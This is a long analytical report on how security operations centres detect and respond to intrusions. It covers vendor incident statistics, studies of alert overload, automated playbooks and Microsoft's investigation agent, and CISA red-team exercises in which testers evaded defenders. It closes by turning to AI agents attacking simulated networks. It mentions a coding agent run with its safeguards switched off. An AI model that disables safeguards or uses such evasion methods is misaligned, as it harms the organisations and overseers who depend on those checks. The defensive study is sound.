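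The share of intrusions that began with an exploit is half as large among Sophos's customers as among Mandiant's. Customer size may explain part of the difference. Unit 42 found that attackers got in through software flaws in 26% of intrusions at its largest customers, compared with 22% overall, and suggested that big, complicated networks are harder to keep patched. If so, cheaper exploits would affect large companies soonest and would change less, at least at first, for small firms that attackers usually enter with stolen passwords.

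The companies also select among their own cases. Unit 42 says that it emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends, which for some topics meant using only part of its data. Sophos left out cases it could not describe clearly or that might identify a customer. Its median dwell time was two days for customers it already monitored and five for those who called it in after an attack. This difference may well show that monitoring works, as Sophos argues, but companies that pay for monitoring probably also take more care in other ways, and a monitoring service will open cases that other victims would never have noticed.

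### Whether attackers' tools still repeat

The same data also indicate how varied attacks are, which affects how useful shared threat indicators can be. Google's researchers began tracking 714 new malware families in 2025, up from 632 the year before, according to Mandiant. Cobalt Strike BEACON, a tool found in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations in 2021, appeared in only 2% in 2025, Help Net Security reports. A list of files from earlier victims would be less useful against such a variety of tools than it was five years ago.

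Sophos found far more repetition. Only five of the 30 tools that attackers used most in 2025 were new to the list, and the 15 Windows programs they misused most were nearly the same as before, in nearly the same order. Sophos concluded that attackers had had no reason to try harder. Its customers are mostly small companies, so it may see less inventive attackers than Mandiant does. Both findings can be true, because a group can replace its own software every few months and keep misusing the same parts of Windows. We would expect this from Bianco's pyramid, though the data come from human attackers, who have to break habits to change their methods.

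### How many intrusions, and how many at once

If agents were already making intrusions plentiful, their number should be rising quickly. CrowdStrike counted about 4% more intrusions in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, when the increase had been 27%. The later count was the first to include automated attacks as well as those with a person at the keyboard. If CrowdStrike did not recount the earlier year in the same way, intrusions by people may have fallen.

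CrowdStrike says that it expected the plateau and that the danger has not declined. It says attackers are moving from crude mass attempts to fewer, more elaborate campaigns. That may be true, but CrowdStrike sells protection and would be unlikely to tell customers they could relax. Its count also depends on how many customers it has and how well it detects intruders. Still, a flat total is evidence against a flood of intrusions before the middle of 2026, even though, for flaws with published exploit code, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw came within 48 hours of publication.

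More alerts don't necessarily mean more attackers, either. CrowdStrike's analysts now have to assess 2.5 times as many leads triggered by AI agents as leads triggered by people. Many of those agents belong to customers and are doing ordinary work, which makes malicious activity harder to pick out. By using these agents, companies are changing the baseline that behavioural monitoring relies on.

No published figure gives the number of intrusions that one company has to handle at the same time, although staffing depends on it. In principle, one could estimate the average by multiplying the number of intruders that arrive per day by the average number of days they stay, but neither quantity is available. Investigators learn about a company only when it calls them, so they do not know how many intrusions it suffers in a year, and they publish the median stay instead of the mean.

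In the first made-up year, the median stay was 11 days but the mean was 59, because a few spies stayed for months. A company with five such intrusions a year would have 0.8 intruders inside on average. Someone who used the median by mistake would get 0.15 and conclude that overlaps were rare.

The closest thing to a measurement dates from 2017, when 91% of Mandiant's customers in the Asia-Pacific region suffered a further campaign after the first, and 82% had significant attacks from more than one group, according to Security Intelligence. In the Americas and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, fewer than half did. These were repeated attacks on organisations that attackers had already targeted, and they may not have overlapped, but they show that even then intrusions were not rare for every company.

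The statistics also leave out the number of attacks that defenders stopped. Unit 42 says its cases are ones where the SOC had called for backup, so an intruder whom a company's own analyst locked out in ten minutes would not appear. Suppose a company faces 100 intrusions and handles 95 itself, so investigators hear of five. If the next year brings 1,000 intrusions and the company, with better tools, handles 995, investigators again hear of five. Their figures would be identical, although attacks had increased tenfold and the defence had kept up. Studies of what happens inside security teams could better reveal such a change.

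### AI in the cases from 2025

The companies disagree about how much AI contributed in 2025. CrowdStrike reports that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89%. Unit 42 believes that attackers went from experimenting with AI to using it routinely, but says much of this use happens on the attackers' own systems, where investigators cannot see it. Sophos could verify only one case of an attacker using generative AI that year, a fake video that the target reported immediately. It says proving that AI wrote a deceptive email is almost impossible.

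These findings conflict less than they appear to. A group may use AI in an attack that it could have carried out without it, and a lack of proof of AI use in the victim's logs is weak evidence that the attacker didn't use it. Kutscher's judgement that 2025 was not the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI falls between the two findings. It carries some weight because his employer sells AI security products and would have gained from saying the opposite.

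The figures predate the AI of late 2026, so they describe how detection and response coped with attackers who were mostly people. Mandiant's cases end in December 2025, Sophos's in October and Unit 42's in September, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. CrowdStrike's count of intrusions runs to June 2026, but Anthropic had restricted the model's release, so few criminals can have had anything as strong by then. The median victim in Mandiant's cases took two weeks to notice the intrusion, which leaves little margin if future attackers are faster.

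## Studies of alerts, analysts and automated response

Investigators hear mostly about intrusions that a security team could not handle alone, so their statistics do not show how stretched the team already was. Other researchers have interviewed analysts, counted alerts and tested the tools, and their work mainly helps show how much spare capacity teams have. A team that already gets more alerts than it can read will struggle if attacks rise sharply, however good its software is.

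### What analysts mean by a false alarm

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports an online survey of 20 practitioners, followed by interviews with 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. Most of the SOCs were contractors that monitored other organisations' networks. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers they could contact, so the sample was not random.

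Of the 20 people surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. The paper's title comes from one interviewee's estimate. This lead analyst said that 99% of alarms were false and added that "we still have to look at them". In the survey, one respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200. When malicious events are rare, only about 1% of even a good detector's alerts are real, according to the base-rate calculation, so a figure of 1% does not prove that the tools are bad.

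The interviewees also used "false" for two different kinds of alarm. Sometimes a tool raises an alarm when nothing relevant has happened. More often, they said, the tool correctly detects what it was looking for, but the activity is legitimate. One analyst called this a benign trigger. For example, a rule that flags outdated versions of Java produces many alarms because many companies knowingly run outdated Java. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, which is also the wording of a database command that deletes data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the SOC could not switch the rule off because it would also detect a real attack.

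This distinction may explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a serious problem. People who attribute an alarm to the company's habits may not see it as a fault in the tool.

Benign triggers depend on how a company works, so they take up analysts' time however many attackers the company faces. A company can save some of that time by updating Java and by telling its analysts more about what other teams are doing. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without mentioning it, although the networking team sat at the next desks. Contractors have more difficulty because they see only the logs that a customer agrees to share. Some interviewees also said that contractors' analysts pass on doubtful alarms for fear of missing something, which leaves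 the customer to investigate them.

Analysts make mistakes even when they have enough time. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) studied 12 SOC staff and found that 83% of their decisions about alerts were correct, though the reasons they gave were often weak. The sample is too small to give a precise error rate. An analyst who is right for a poor reason may do worse when facing an unfamiliar attack.

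### Small teams and unfinished work

In the 2025 survey of SOCs by the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, the most common team size was two to ten people, and 79% of SOCs worked around the clock. Round-the-clock cover is hard for teams that small. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness. A team of ten can have two people on duty at any time, and a team of five can have one, as Capita did.

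Such teams can receive far more alerts than they could read. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in large companies with fewer than 20 analysts. Even 20 analysts reading alerts for a full eight-hour day would have less than six seconds for each one. In practice a SIEM combines many alerts into fewer alarms, and analysts start with those that look most serious.

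Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, report from Microsoft's internal measurements that an organisation can see up to 232 incidents (groups of related alerts) a day and that 51% are never resolved. Analysts may have looked at some of the unresolved incidents without formally closing them, and Microsoft sells software to deal with the backlog. Still, if even half of the unresolved incidents were not properly investigated, many teams have no spare capacity.

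The queue calculation also needs adjusting because it assumes that every case waits its turn, whereas real teams ration their attention by leaving the least urgent cases alone. Extra attacks may therefore have little effect on how fast a team answers its top alerts while adding to the number nobody opens. How much harm this does depends on whether the ranking is right. The ranking failed at the American retailer Target in 2013, a case that Alahmadi and colleagues retell. A detection product costing $1.6 million flagged the attackers' malware, and a SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to one in Minneapolis, which took no action.

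### What 115 million alerts contained

Estimating how often alerts accompany real attacks requires records of both, not just interviews. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained all the network alerts that a working SOC recorded between 2018 and 2022, about 115 million, or nearly 80,000 a day. The SOC protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. Yang's (2024) slides on the work list 227 reports of true attacks there between 2002 and 2022, or about 11 a year. If that average held during the four years of alerts, the SOC received around two and a half million alerts for each successful attack.

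The paper's title adds a category that the interviews mostly left out, failed attempts. An alert about a failed attempt is correct, because the attempt is hostile, but it usually needs no response. Attempts were plentiful long before AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a sceptical essay on fighting AI with AI, points out that the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread by itself between computers and networks and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million machines. A SOC can ignore most attempts only because preventive layers make nearly all of them fail.

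At a site like this one, successful intrusions are scarce, and a change in their number would be hard to see in the total number of alerts. Suppose each successful attack sets off 1,000 alerts and agents make successful attacks ten times as common. The centre would go from about one intrusion a month to one every three days, which would greatly change its staff's work. Yet the alerts from all those intrusions would make up less than half a percent of the yearly total.

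The centre is unusual because it serves outside researchers and keeps part of its network open to them. An ordinary company would probably see fewer attempts from outside. The alerts also came from network monitoring, and software on individual machines might catch intruders more reliably.

### Alerts from the company's own AI

Companies' own use of AI tools has meanwhile become a new source of benign alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), in which a security company reviews its customers' alerts, reports that alerts set off by AI tools rose 685% between February and June 2026. The company classed 94.1% of these alerts, which numbered about 73,000, as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards switched off, and 0.02%, or around 15, as real attacks.

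Despite the 685% rise, AI tools accounted for only 0.43% of the 16.9 million alerts reviewed. Another rise of the same size from that level would add about 3% to the total, but a third would add more than a fifth. Four months of growth from a very low base are a weak guide to the next four. The company also has a commercial interest in the trend.

The cause of the false alerts matters more than their current number. Developers' coding agents routinely open command shells, read stored credentials and download software, and detection software cannot distinguish this from the early stages of an intrusion. CrowdStrike's count of leads triggered by AI agents was evidence of the same problem. A company can therefore weaken its own detection by using coding agents, even if nothing about the attackers changes.

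### What product tests can show

Buyers often consult the ATT&CK Evaluations to learn how well detection software works. MITRE runs these tests on products that their makers volunteer. Its staff replay a real hacking group's known behaviour step by step in a test network and record which steps each product detected and how well it explained them, but they do not rank the products. In the round published in December 2025, they imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for deceiving help desks, and Mustang Panda, which Western governments link to China. That round was the first to include attacks on cloud services.

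The top results are close to perfect. CrowdStrike announced that it had detected every step in that round with no false alarms. Other large suppliers, including Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, did not take part, so the results do not cover the whole market. Before the previous round, published in 2024, MITRE did not count false alarms, so a product could do well by flagging almost everything. MITRE began counting them by mixing harmless activity in with the attack.

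A product that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise many in use, because a test can include only a limited number of harmless actions. If a product flagged none of 100 harmless actions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For a company that records a million events a day, that would mean 30,000 false alerts a day. The benign triggers in Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews came from the peculiarities of particular companies, which no shared test network can reproduce.

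The evaluations show that good products can detect the actions of known groups, but they don't test the response to alerts, which is what most often failed in the real cases. Capita's EDR flagged the attacker within eight minutes, and Target's product flagged the malware, so a better detection score would not have protected either company. The evaluations run a small number of scripted intrusions while the supplier's own experts watch the screen, so they don't reproduce the effects of an alert backlog or a night shift.

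### What a playbook does

If people are too few or too slow, software can do some of their work. A SOAR playbook is in effect a small program that connects a company's security tools. Its author specifies the alert that starts it, the information it should gather, the conditions for each branch and the action at its end. For a suspicious file on a laptop, a playbook might look up the laptop's owner, check whether the file has appeared on other machines, open a ticket and, if the file is on a list of known malware, cut the laptop off from the network.

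Companies usually automate the steps that gather information, since an unnecessary lookup harms nobody. Steps that interrupt somebody's work, such as isolating a server or disabling an account, more often wait for a person's approval. Sometimes the SOC cannot give that approval. One contractor's lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team only monitored networks and notified customers, and had no authority to shut down communications. Target's detection product could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues think turning off such functions is common, because most SOCs have learned from false alarms to distrust any automatic decision that could disrupt the business.

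In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), Bridges, Rice and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported what they described as the first hands-on study of SOAR tools. They built a simulated network with a full set of SOC software and had 24 participants investigate incidents with six commercial products. The tools made investigations more efficient and reduced the need to switch between programs, but the tickets that analysts wrote became less accurate and less complete. Results depended heavily on how the tool was configured, and senior analysts worried about too much automation. Participants tended to do slightly worse with the products they liked better.

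The fall in ticket quality could matter more than it seems, because Lockheed Martin's method of defence worked by having analysts record each attempt fully and use the details against the next one. A team that closes cases faster but records less detail may handle current alerts better while taking longer to recognise later intruders. The study was small and the products have since changed, so it is better evidence that this trade-off exists than of how large it is.

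Playbooks handle new types of incident poorly because the people who write them have to foresee each situation. If an intrusion doesn't match any playbook's starting condition, none runs. A coincidental match triggers the wrong playbook, which may isolate a machine that investigators needed or leave the intruder's real foothold in place. Many companies therefore add an approval step, which causes problems when several incidents arrive at once.

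Suppose a playbook needs two minutes to collect evidence, and one duty manager then takes five minutes to read the case and approve isolation. A single incident takes seven minutes. If ten start at once, the software collects the evidence for all ten in two minutes, but the manager approves the tenth isolation only after 52. Only five of the ten would be contained within 29 minutes, the average time that criminal groups took to reach a second machine in 2025. Faster software would save at most two minutes. Approving isolation in advance would save far more, but some machines would be isolated wrongly.

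### An agent that looks for what the alerts missed

Playbooks follow steps written in advance. An AI agent can choose its next step based on what it has just found, which might help with incidents nobody foresaw. Freitas and Gharib's study of Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which runs for tens of thousands of organisations, is the most detailed public account of such an agent working across many companies.

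The agent starts from incidents that other software has already ranked as important. It gathers related activity from the company's records, such as logins, emails and processes, and arranges it in a timeline. It then forms possible explanations, including innocent ones, and looks for evidence for and against each. After two rounds of this, it raises a new alert if it has found malicious activity that existing alerts did not cover. It suppresses any alert it cannot support with evidence.

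The agent raised alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 80.1% correct. The rate was lowest, at 72.9%, for alerts about how an intruder first got in, because an unusual login often has little surrounding evidence. Microsoft's experts reviewed a separate sample of 1,764 alerts and judged only 1.5% redundant or of little value.

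Four correct alerts out of five is far better than the one in 100 that some analysts described, but the comparison favours the agent because it examines incidents that software has already picked out as serious. Real attacks are much more common among these than in the raw stream. Customers also chose which alerts to grade, and nobody knows whether they were more likely to grade good alerts or bad ones. The grades came from 208 organisations, and the ten most active provided 23% of them, so a handful of customers did not decide the result.

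Precision also does not measure how much the agent misses. To estimate this, the researchers took ten complex incidents, removed all the alerts about one phase of each attack, and tested whether the agent could rediscover that phase from the remaining data. With a newer model, GPT-5.4, the agent found about 66% of what they had hidden, and 97% of what it reported was right. The sample was small, and an average of about ten other alerts remained visible in each incident. The test therefore shows that the agent can fill in missing parts of an intrusion that a company has already noticed, but it would have nowhere to start if an intruder set off no alerts.

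When the agent handled one incident at a time, the median investigation took 28 minutes. The median cost of the model's work was $2.04, excluding computing and storage, and one investigation in 20 cost more than $7.82. An organisation with 232 incidents a day could have the agent examine all of them for roughly $470 at the median price, though the expensive cases would push the real bill higher. Investigation by people is limited by the number of analysts, but at a few dollars a case it no longer has to be scarce, and a company could buy more of it in a week with many incidents.

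The agent's speed is a bigger problem than its cost. Its 28 minutes would use up almost all of the 29-minute average breakout time, and someone or something would still have to contain the intruder. A faster model would not help much, because collecting and preparing data takes 89% of the time on average. The typical data theft in 2025 took days, so the agent would finish well in time.

It also adds work at the end of the process. Microsoft designed it to find gaps and leaves sorting and closing incidents to other products. A team that never resolves half its incidents would get better information about them and, in about one case in seven, another alert to read. As long as a person has to decide what to do, making investigation easier moves the bottleneck to that decision.

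### Letting software act

The British government's cyber agency, the NCSC, urges caution about letting software make the decision. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, set out the case in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). He begins with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

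An attacker's software gets clear feedback on whether an exploit worked or malware reported back. Automated tools do well with this kind of feedback because they can try, fail and try again. Defensive work often lacks such feedback, according to the argument Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A quiet week may mean that a new rule worked or that nobody attacked. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender acts on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

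The argument is strongest for repairs and configuration changes. It is weaker for an intruder already inside a network, who knows whether a command ran but not whether a SOC analyst has seen it and is watching. As long as the defenders keep quiet, the attacker is the one with the ambiguous signal. Some defensive tasks also give clear results. A team that closes a route between two parts of a network can test immediately whether a connection still gets through, although it may learn only later which business process relied on the route.

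Chismon does not reject automation. The NCSC proposes judging the risk of an automated action by its reach (how many systems it touches), impact (how much harm a mistake would do), criticality (how important the systems are), predictability (how sure one can be of the result) and reversibility (how easily somebody can undo it). Common responses can differ widely on these criteria.

| Criterion | Isolating one employee's laptop | Changing a firewall rule for the whole company |
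|---|---|---|
| Reach | One machine | Every system behind the firewall |
| Impact of a mistake | One person cannot work | Many services may stop |
| Criticality | Usually low | Often high |
| Predictability | The laptop goes offline | Unclear, if nobody knows what relies on the old rule |
| Reversibility | Reconnect it in minutes | Restore the rule, but lost orders or data may not come back |

By these criteria, Capita could safely have isolated the first laptop automatically. Automatic action would have been harder to justify once the attacker held an administrator account, because the useful responses then affect far more machines. Automation is therefore safest early in an intrusion, when alerts also tend to be least certain. Microsoft's agent was also least accurate about first access.

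The five criteria measure the danger of acting and leave out the danger of waiting, which grows as intruders get faster. A rough calculation can include both. If a fraction *p* of alerts are real, acting on all of them automatically is worthwhile when

harm prevented per real intrusion > (1 − *p*) / *p* × cost of a wrong action.

If 1% of alerts are real, automated response is worthwhile only when the harm it prevents in a real attack is at least 99 times the harm of interrupting somebody who did nothing wrong. If 80% are real, the harm prevented only has to be a quarter of the harm of a mistaken interruption. The 99-fold condition could hold for a laptop, where a mistake may lose an hour's work, but probably would not for a payment system.

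This threshold falls when attacks become common, because a larger share of alerts are then real. In the earlier base-rate example, a hundredfold rise in malicious events raised that share from under 1% to nearly half, so the harm needed to justify automatic containment fell from about 110 times the cost of a mistake to about the same as that cost. A company that was right to refuse automatic containment when intrusions were rare could be wrong to refuse it later, even if its software and the cost of a mistake stayed the same. Managers who decided this years ago, as Target's did, would have to reconsider.

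Early tests of AI that responds to attacks have been small. In *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), a language model investigated a simulated ransomware attack but could respond only with a network block from an approved list. Ordinary software checked the model's report before carrying out the block. The system contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four others the software rejected the model's report because it was in the wrong format, and in one the model chose not to act.

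The design limits the damage a mistaken or deceived model could do, which fits the NCSC's concern with reach. But 18 trials are too few to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 85%, and every trial used the same kind of attack. Barbieri and colleagues note that a backup can look much like a theft of data, but they did not measure how often the system would block harmless traffic, and Chismon's argument depends on that rate.

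The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a national system that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the agency, in announcing the system, warned that attackers working at machine speed would leave fewer opportunities for detection and response. Chismon accepts that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe, and advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts, while they keep improving their security in the traditional way.

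Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, applies Flake's maxim to small businesses. Heaton argues that if approvals and budgets delay a company's defences, a director can take an afternoon to authorise a patching window or the replacement of an old server, which no product can do.

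## Red-team exercises against working organisations

A red team is a group authorised to test an organisation's defences by attacking it. Unlike product tests, its exercises include the organisation's real network, its usual backlog of alerts and whoever is on shift. Usually only a few people inside the organisation, called trusted agents, know about the exercise.

CISA publishes the most detailed accounts of these exercises. Its teams first try to reach the organisation's most sensitive systems undetected. In many exercises they then deliberately make their activity easier to detect, to find out what it takes to get a response.

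### Thirteen noisy events

CISA (2023) described a three-month exercise in 2022 at a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States. The operator, whose security CISA considered mature, had asked for the test. The team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses, so it had to deceive employees by email. It then took over a domain controller (a server that decides who may log in to a Windows network) and moved between several sites. During this quiet phase, CISA saw no sign that anyone had noticed.

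The team then staged 13 events that should have triggered a response, but 10 did not. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes nearly the same events at another infrastructure organisation.

| Event | Operator tested in 2022 | Organisation in the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk collection of account information | Someone or something stopped it, and the machine went for forensic examination | Defenders identified the tool and blocked one of the team's servers for a time |
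| Sending out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data | No reaction | A filter probably stopped the first attempt; the second succeeded, and defenders cut off the machine hours later |
| Creating an account with the highest privileges | No reaction | Someone had switched the alert off; it worked when the team tried again with the alert on |
| Running a well-known malicious file on a domain controller | Antivirus software removed it | Security software removed it |
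| Simulated ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it, and defenders then found every affected machine |

The second organisation did better, but much of its defence was automated and staff often failed to follow up. CISA pointed out that a known malicious tool on a domain controller should lead to an urgent investigation, even if software removes it. One of the nine users who saw the simulated ransomware kept closing it and carried on working.

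A single team caused all these events and was trying to attract attention, so the number, speed or cleverness of the attackers cannot explain the failures.

### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA can test federal agencies without warning. In 2023 it spent about eight months testing one agency in a SILENTSHIELD exercise, which imitates a hostile state. According to CISA's July 2024 advisory, the team got in through a known flaw the agency had left unpatched for three months, and separately through a phishing email. The team promptly told the trusted agents about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch. Exploit code became public about two weeks after the team got in. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, though the advisory doesn't make clear whether this happened at the same agency.

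The team took full control of the agency's Windows network and crossed into a partner organisation. The agency's EDR caught several of the team's tools, including the file from the deceptive email, but staff did not always check EDR alerts as part of their daily routine. One afternoon a bug in the team's own software produced eight gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the agency's tools did not flag it as abnormal. System administrators noticed something odd and investigated it for weeks without the SOC knowing.

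After five months, the red team told the SOC about the intrusion. That is a little longer than the 122-day median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases in 2025. The agency still did not appear to be investigating, so without CISA's message the intrusion might never have been counted in such statistics. The agency also kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days.

The exercise also tested how much defenders rely on attackers repeating themselves. CISA's red team used more than seven different tools for remote control. When defenders found one, they wrote detection rules based on it, which uncovered several similar files but none of the other six types. CISA reported that the defenders were used to catching their own internal red teams, and that an attacker with different habits got past nearly all their detections. Preparing this variety took CISA's testers skill and time, but AI agents may make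 it easier.

CISA recommends monitoring behaviour because "nearly all adversaries perform the same basic steps", such as running commands and obtaining credentials. This reason does not depend on attackers being slow to learn new habits, so it should hold against agents too. CISA worked with the agency's staff for the last three months of the exercise, and the staff became faster at responding to known methods and found activity they had missed.

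### What defenders did once they knew

The organisation in the November 2024 report had asked for its exercise, which lasted about three months. An EDR product that the testers did not know about blocked the files in their first phishing emails and raised an alert. Nobody read the alert, so the defenders did not learn that someone was trying to get in.

The team then found another way in. Security staff had warned managers about outdated software on a web server, and the managers had accepted the risk. An outside researcher in the organisation's bug-reporting programme later broke in through that software and apparently left behind a tool for controlling the server, which CISA's team found and used. In CISA's view, the managers had misjudged how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do. Managers who leave a known flaw open because they think an attack is unlikely are assuming that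 attackers are scarce.

CISA considered the weakness so serious that it formally notified the organisation, and the defenders began to search. They declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks they cut the red team's access to four machines, which forced it to spend time rebuilding. They made one discovery through behavioural monitoring, when staff noticed an administrator's key in use at unusual times and for unusually long periods. Eventually the trusted agents and the red team agreed that the defenders should stop evicting the red team so that the test could continue.

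Even so, the team took over a domain controller about two weeks after getting in, and it reached some of the sensitive systems. The defenders detected little on the Windows side of the network. The team also stayed on older machines without EDR for the whole exercise.

CISA concluded that the organisation had relied too heavily on EDR and had too little protection at the network level. EDR detected only a few of the red team's files, and monitoring traffic between machines could have caught some of what it missed. CISA also noted that limiting the damage would have required shutting down a critical server, which would have disabled hundreds of systems. A SOC might hesitate to do that after one alert, and automating it would be risky by the NCSC's criteria of reach and criticality.

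### Two security teams, one red team

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two exercises it had run at the same time, one at a water utility and one at a government services organisation. *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), by WaterISAC, the water industry's body for sharing security information, says the methods were nearly identical. The attackers were therefore much the same in both places, so most of the difference in results must come from the defenders and their networks.

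The testers got into both organisations, but the utility quickly isolated them (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (IntelFusions, 2026), a secondary account of the advisory, reports that the utility's staff took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. These times, all shorter than criminal groups' 29-minute average breakout time, suggest that a well-run SOC can already contain some intrusions within minutes. CISA has since called for faster containment of intrusions run by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

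At the government organisation, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones. IntelFusions says the testers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed the intrusion. According to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), the organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA reported it.

After the utility shut the testers out, CISA continued the exercise on the assumption that an attacker was already inside. The utility's SOC caught some of what followed, but the testers still gained full control of its Windows network and reached sensitive systems and cloud services, as they had at the government organisation. A SOC that is good at stopping intruders at the first machine may therefore still fail to contain one that gets further.

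### Tests of British financial firms

British financial regulators run a similar programme called CBEST. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the regulators require important firms to take part, and the testers attack live systems. The firms do not volunteer, but they are hardly typical companies either, because the regulators pick them for their importance.

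The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments. Some firms had poorly tuned monitoring or EDR and were less able to detect an attack early or notice data leaving. Others did not inspect their network traffic well enough to recognise attackers hiding in it. Testers also exploited weak or badly stored passwords, unpatched systems, poorly separated networks and help desks that did little to check who was calling. The Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) had already reported continuing gaps in basic defences.

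The Bank does not report how many firms had each weakness, so a finding could describe one firm or all 13. It also does not report how long the testers stayed undetected. The findings are still useful because these firms have more money for security than most companies and know that regulators will test them. The firms also rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target, with their day-to-day intelligence work rated highest. Good information about attackers evidently does not guarantee well-tuned detection, though the two assessments measured different things.

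The Bank urges firms to change testing companies between assessments, because different testers use different methods. SILENTSHIELD illustrated the danger of keeping the same testers, since that agency had learned to catch the red teams it already knew.

### Would more attackers make unread alerts better or worse?

At several of these organisations there was a real alert, but nobody acted on it. Whether a rise in attacks would help depends on why nobody did.

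In some exercises, defenders missed the red team because of a faulty routine, such as a switched-off alert or a daily procedure that left out EDR. More attackers would then produce more unread alerts, and each would have the same freedom as CISA's team, so the damage would grow with their number. The government organisation tested in 2026 missed its red team because it had too many false alarms. More failed attacks there would add more alerts and make a quiet intruder even harder to notice.

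The outlook is more hopeful if staff ignore alerts because they don't expect a real attack. The defenders at the federal agency and at the organisation in the November 2024 report did much better once they knew someone was inside, so they had partly lacked a reason to look. More attacks could give them one. Suppose a SOC has a 5% chance of noticing any one intrusion. With one intrusion a year it will probably notice nothing, but with 20 it has a 64% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). A thorough search might then uncover the others.

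Defenders who learned this way would, on average, miss 19 of the 20 intruders at first, and some intruders would have finished before the search began. In the 2024 case, defenders took several weeks to push back one team and did not remove it completely. Dealing with several intruders at once would probably take longer, though every exercise had only one.

A competent SOC has more to lose from a rise in attacks than one that notices nothing. Suppose the utility's SOC stops 90% of intruders at the first machine. One attacker has a 10% chance of getting past that machine, but if ten attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. The government organisation could not stop even one capable intruder, so until CISA arrived it depended on few people trying to break in.

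### What stopped the testers

Some controls stopped the team without anyone noticing an attack. In 2022, a request for a second login factor kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team also tried to crack the passwords of 610 service accounts (accounts that software uses to log in) and failed on all of them. In the exercise published in November 2024, it again cracked none of the 115 it tried. It also found no route to the network of devices that control physical equipment, although it reached a database fed by those devices and a screen for monitoring them.

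These are the exercises' best examples of controls that would work against many attackers as well as one, but the time limits make this less certain. In 2022 the quiet phase ended before the team could try to get around the login request or carry out a promising plan for reaching a second sensitive system. The login request may therefore have been a hard barrier, or it may only have slowed the team for longer than the exercise lasted. An attacker with no deadline, or with many agents working in parallel, could find out which it was.

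### Who gets tested, and how

CISA has published only a few such exercises. Organisations asked for most of them, and CISA writes the reports with the organisations it tested. Those that volunteer may care more about security than others or have particular reason to worry. CISA also has an interest in publishing cases that teach a lesson. In 2024 it reported that its teams usually gain access to the system that controls Windows accounts, and that few defenders can secure and monitor it quickly. This observation draws on more exercises than the published ones, but CISA gave no figures.

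The rules of an exercise can make a defence look better or worse than it is. Unlike criminals, CISA's testers report dangerous flaws to the organisation they are attacking, and the defenders in the 2024 case began their search after such a report. The testers also avoid real damage, so nobody finds out whether the defenders would have noticed theft or sabotage in time to limit it. But the testers work hard to go unnoticed, and a SOC that missed them might still catch the many criminals who take less care.

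The exercises also cannot measure how a SOC copes with several intrusions at once, when its staffing matters most. Testing that with people would need several skilled teams at the same organisation, and testers are scarce too. In September 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was dropping the assessments because of its workload.

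## Tests of AI agents attacking whole networks

A human red team can put only a few skilled attackers into a network at a time, while AI agents are easier to run in large numbers. Researchers have measured how far agents get on their own, mostly in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attackers or defenders. In about two years, agents went from stalling early in attacks on a poorly protected network to taking over a well-protected one on every attempt. No security team was defending those networks, so the results show how well agents get through controls but not whether a working SOC would have stopped them.

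### The 32-step company

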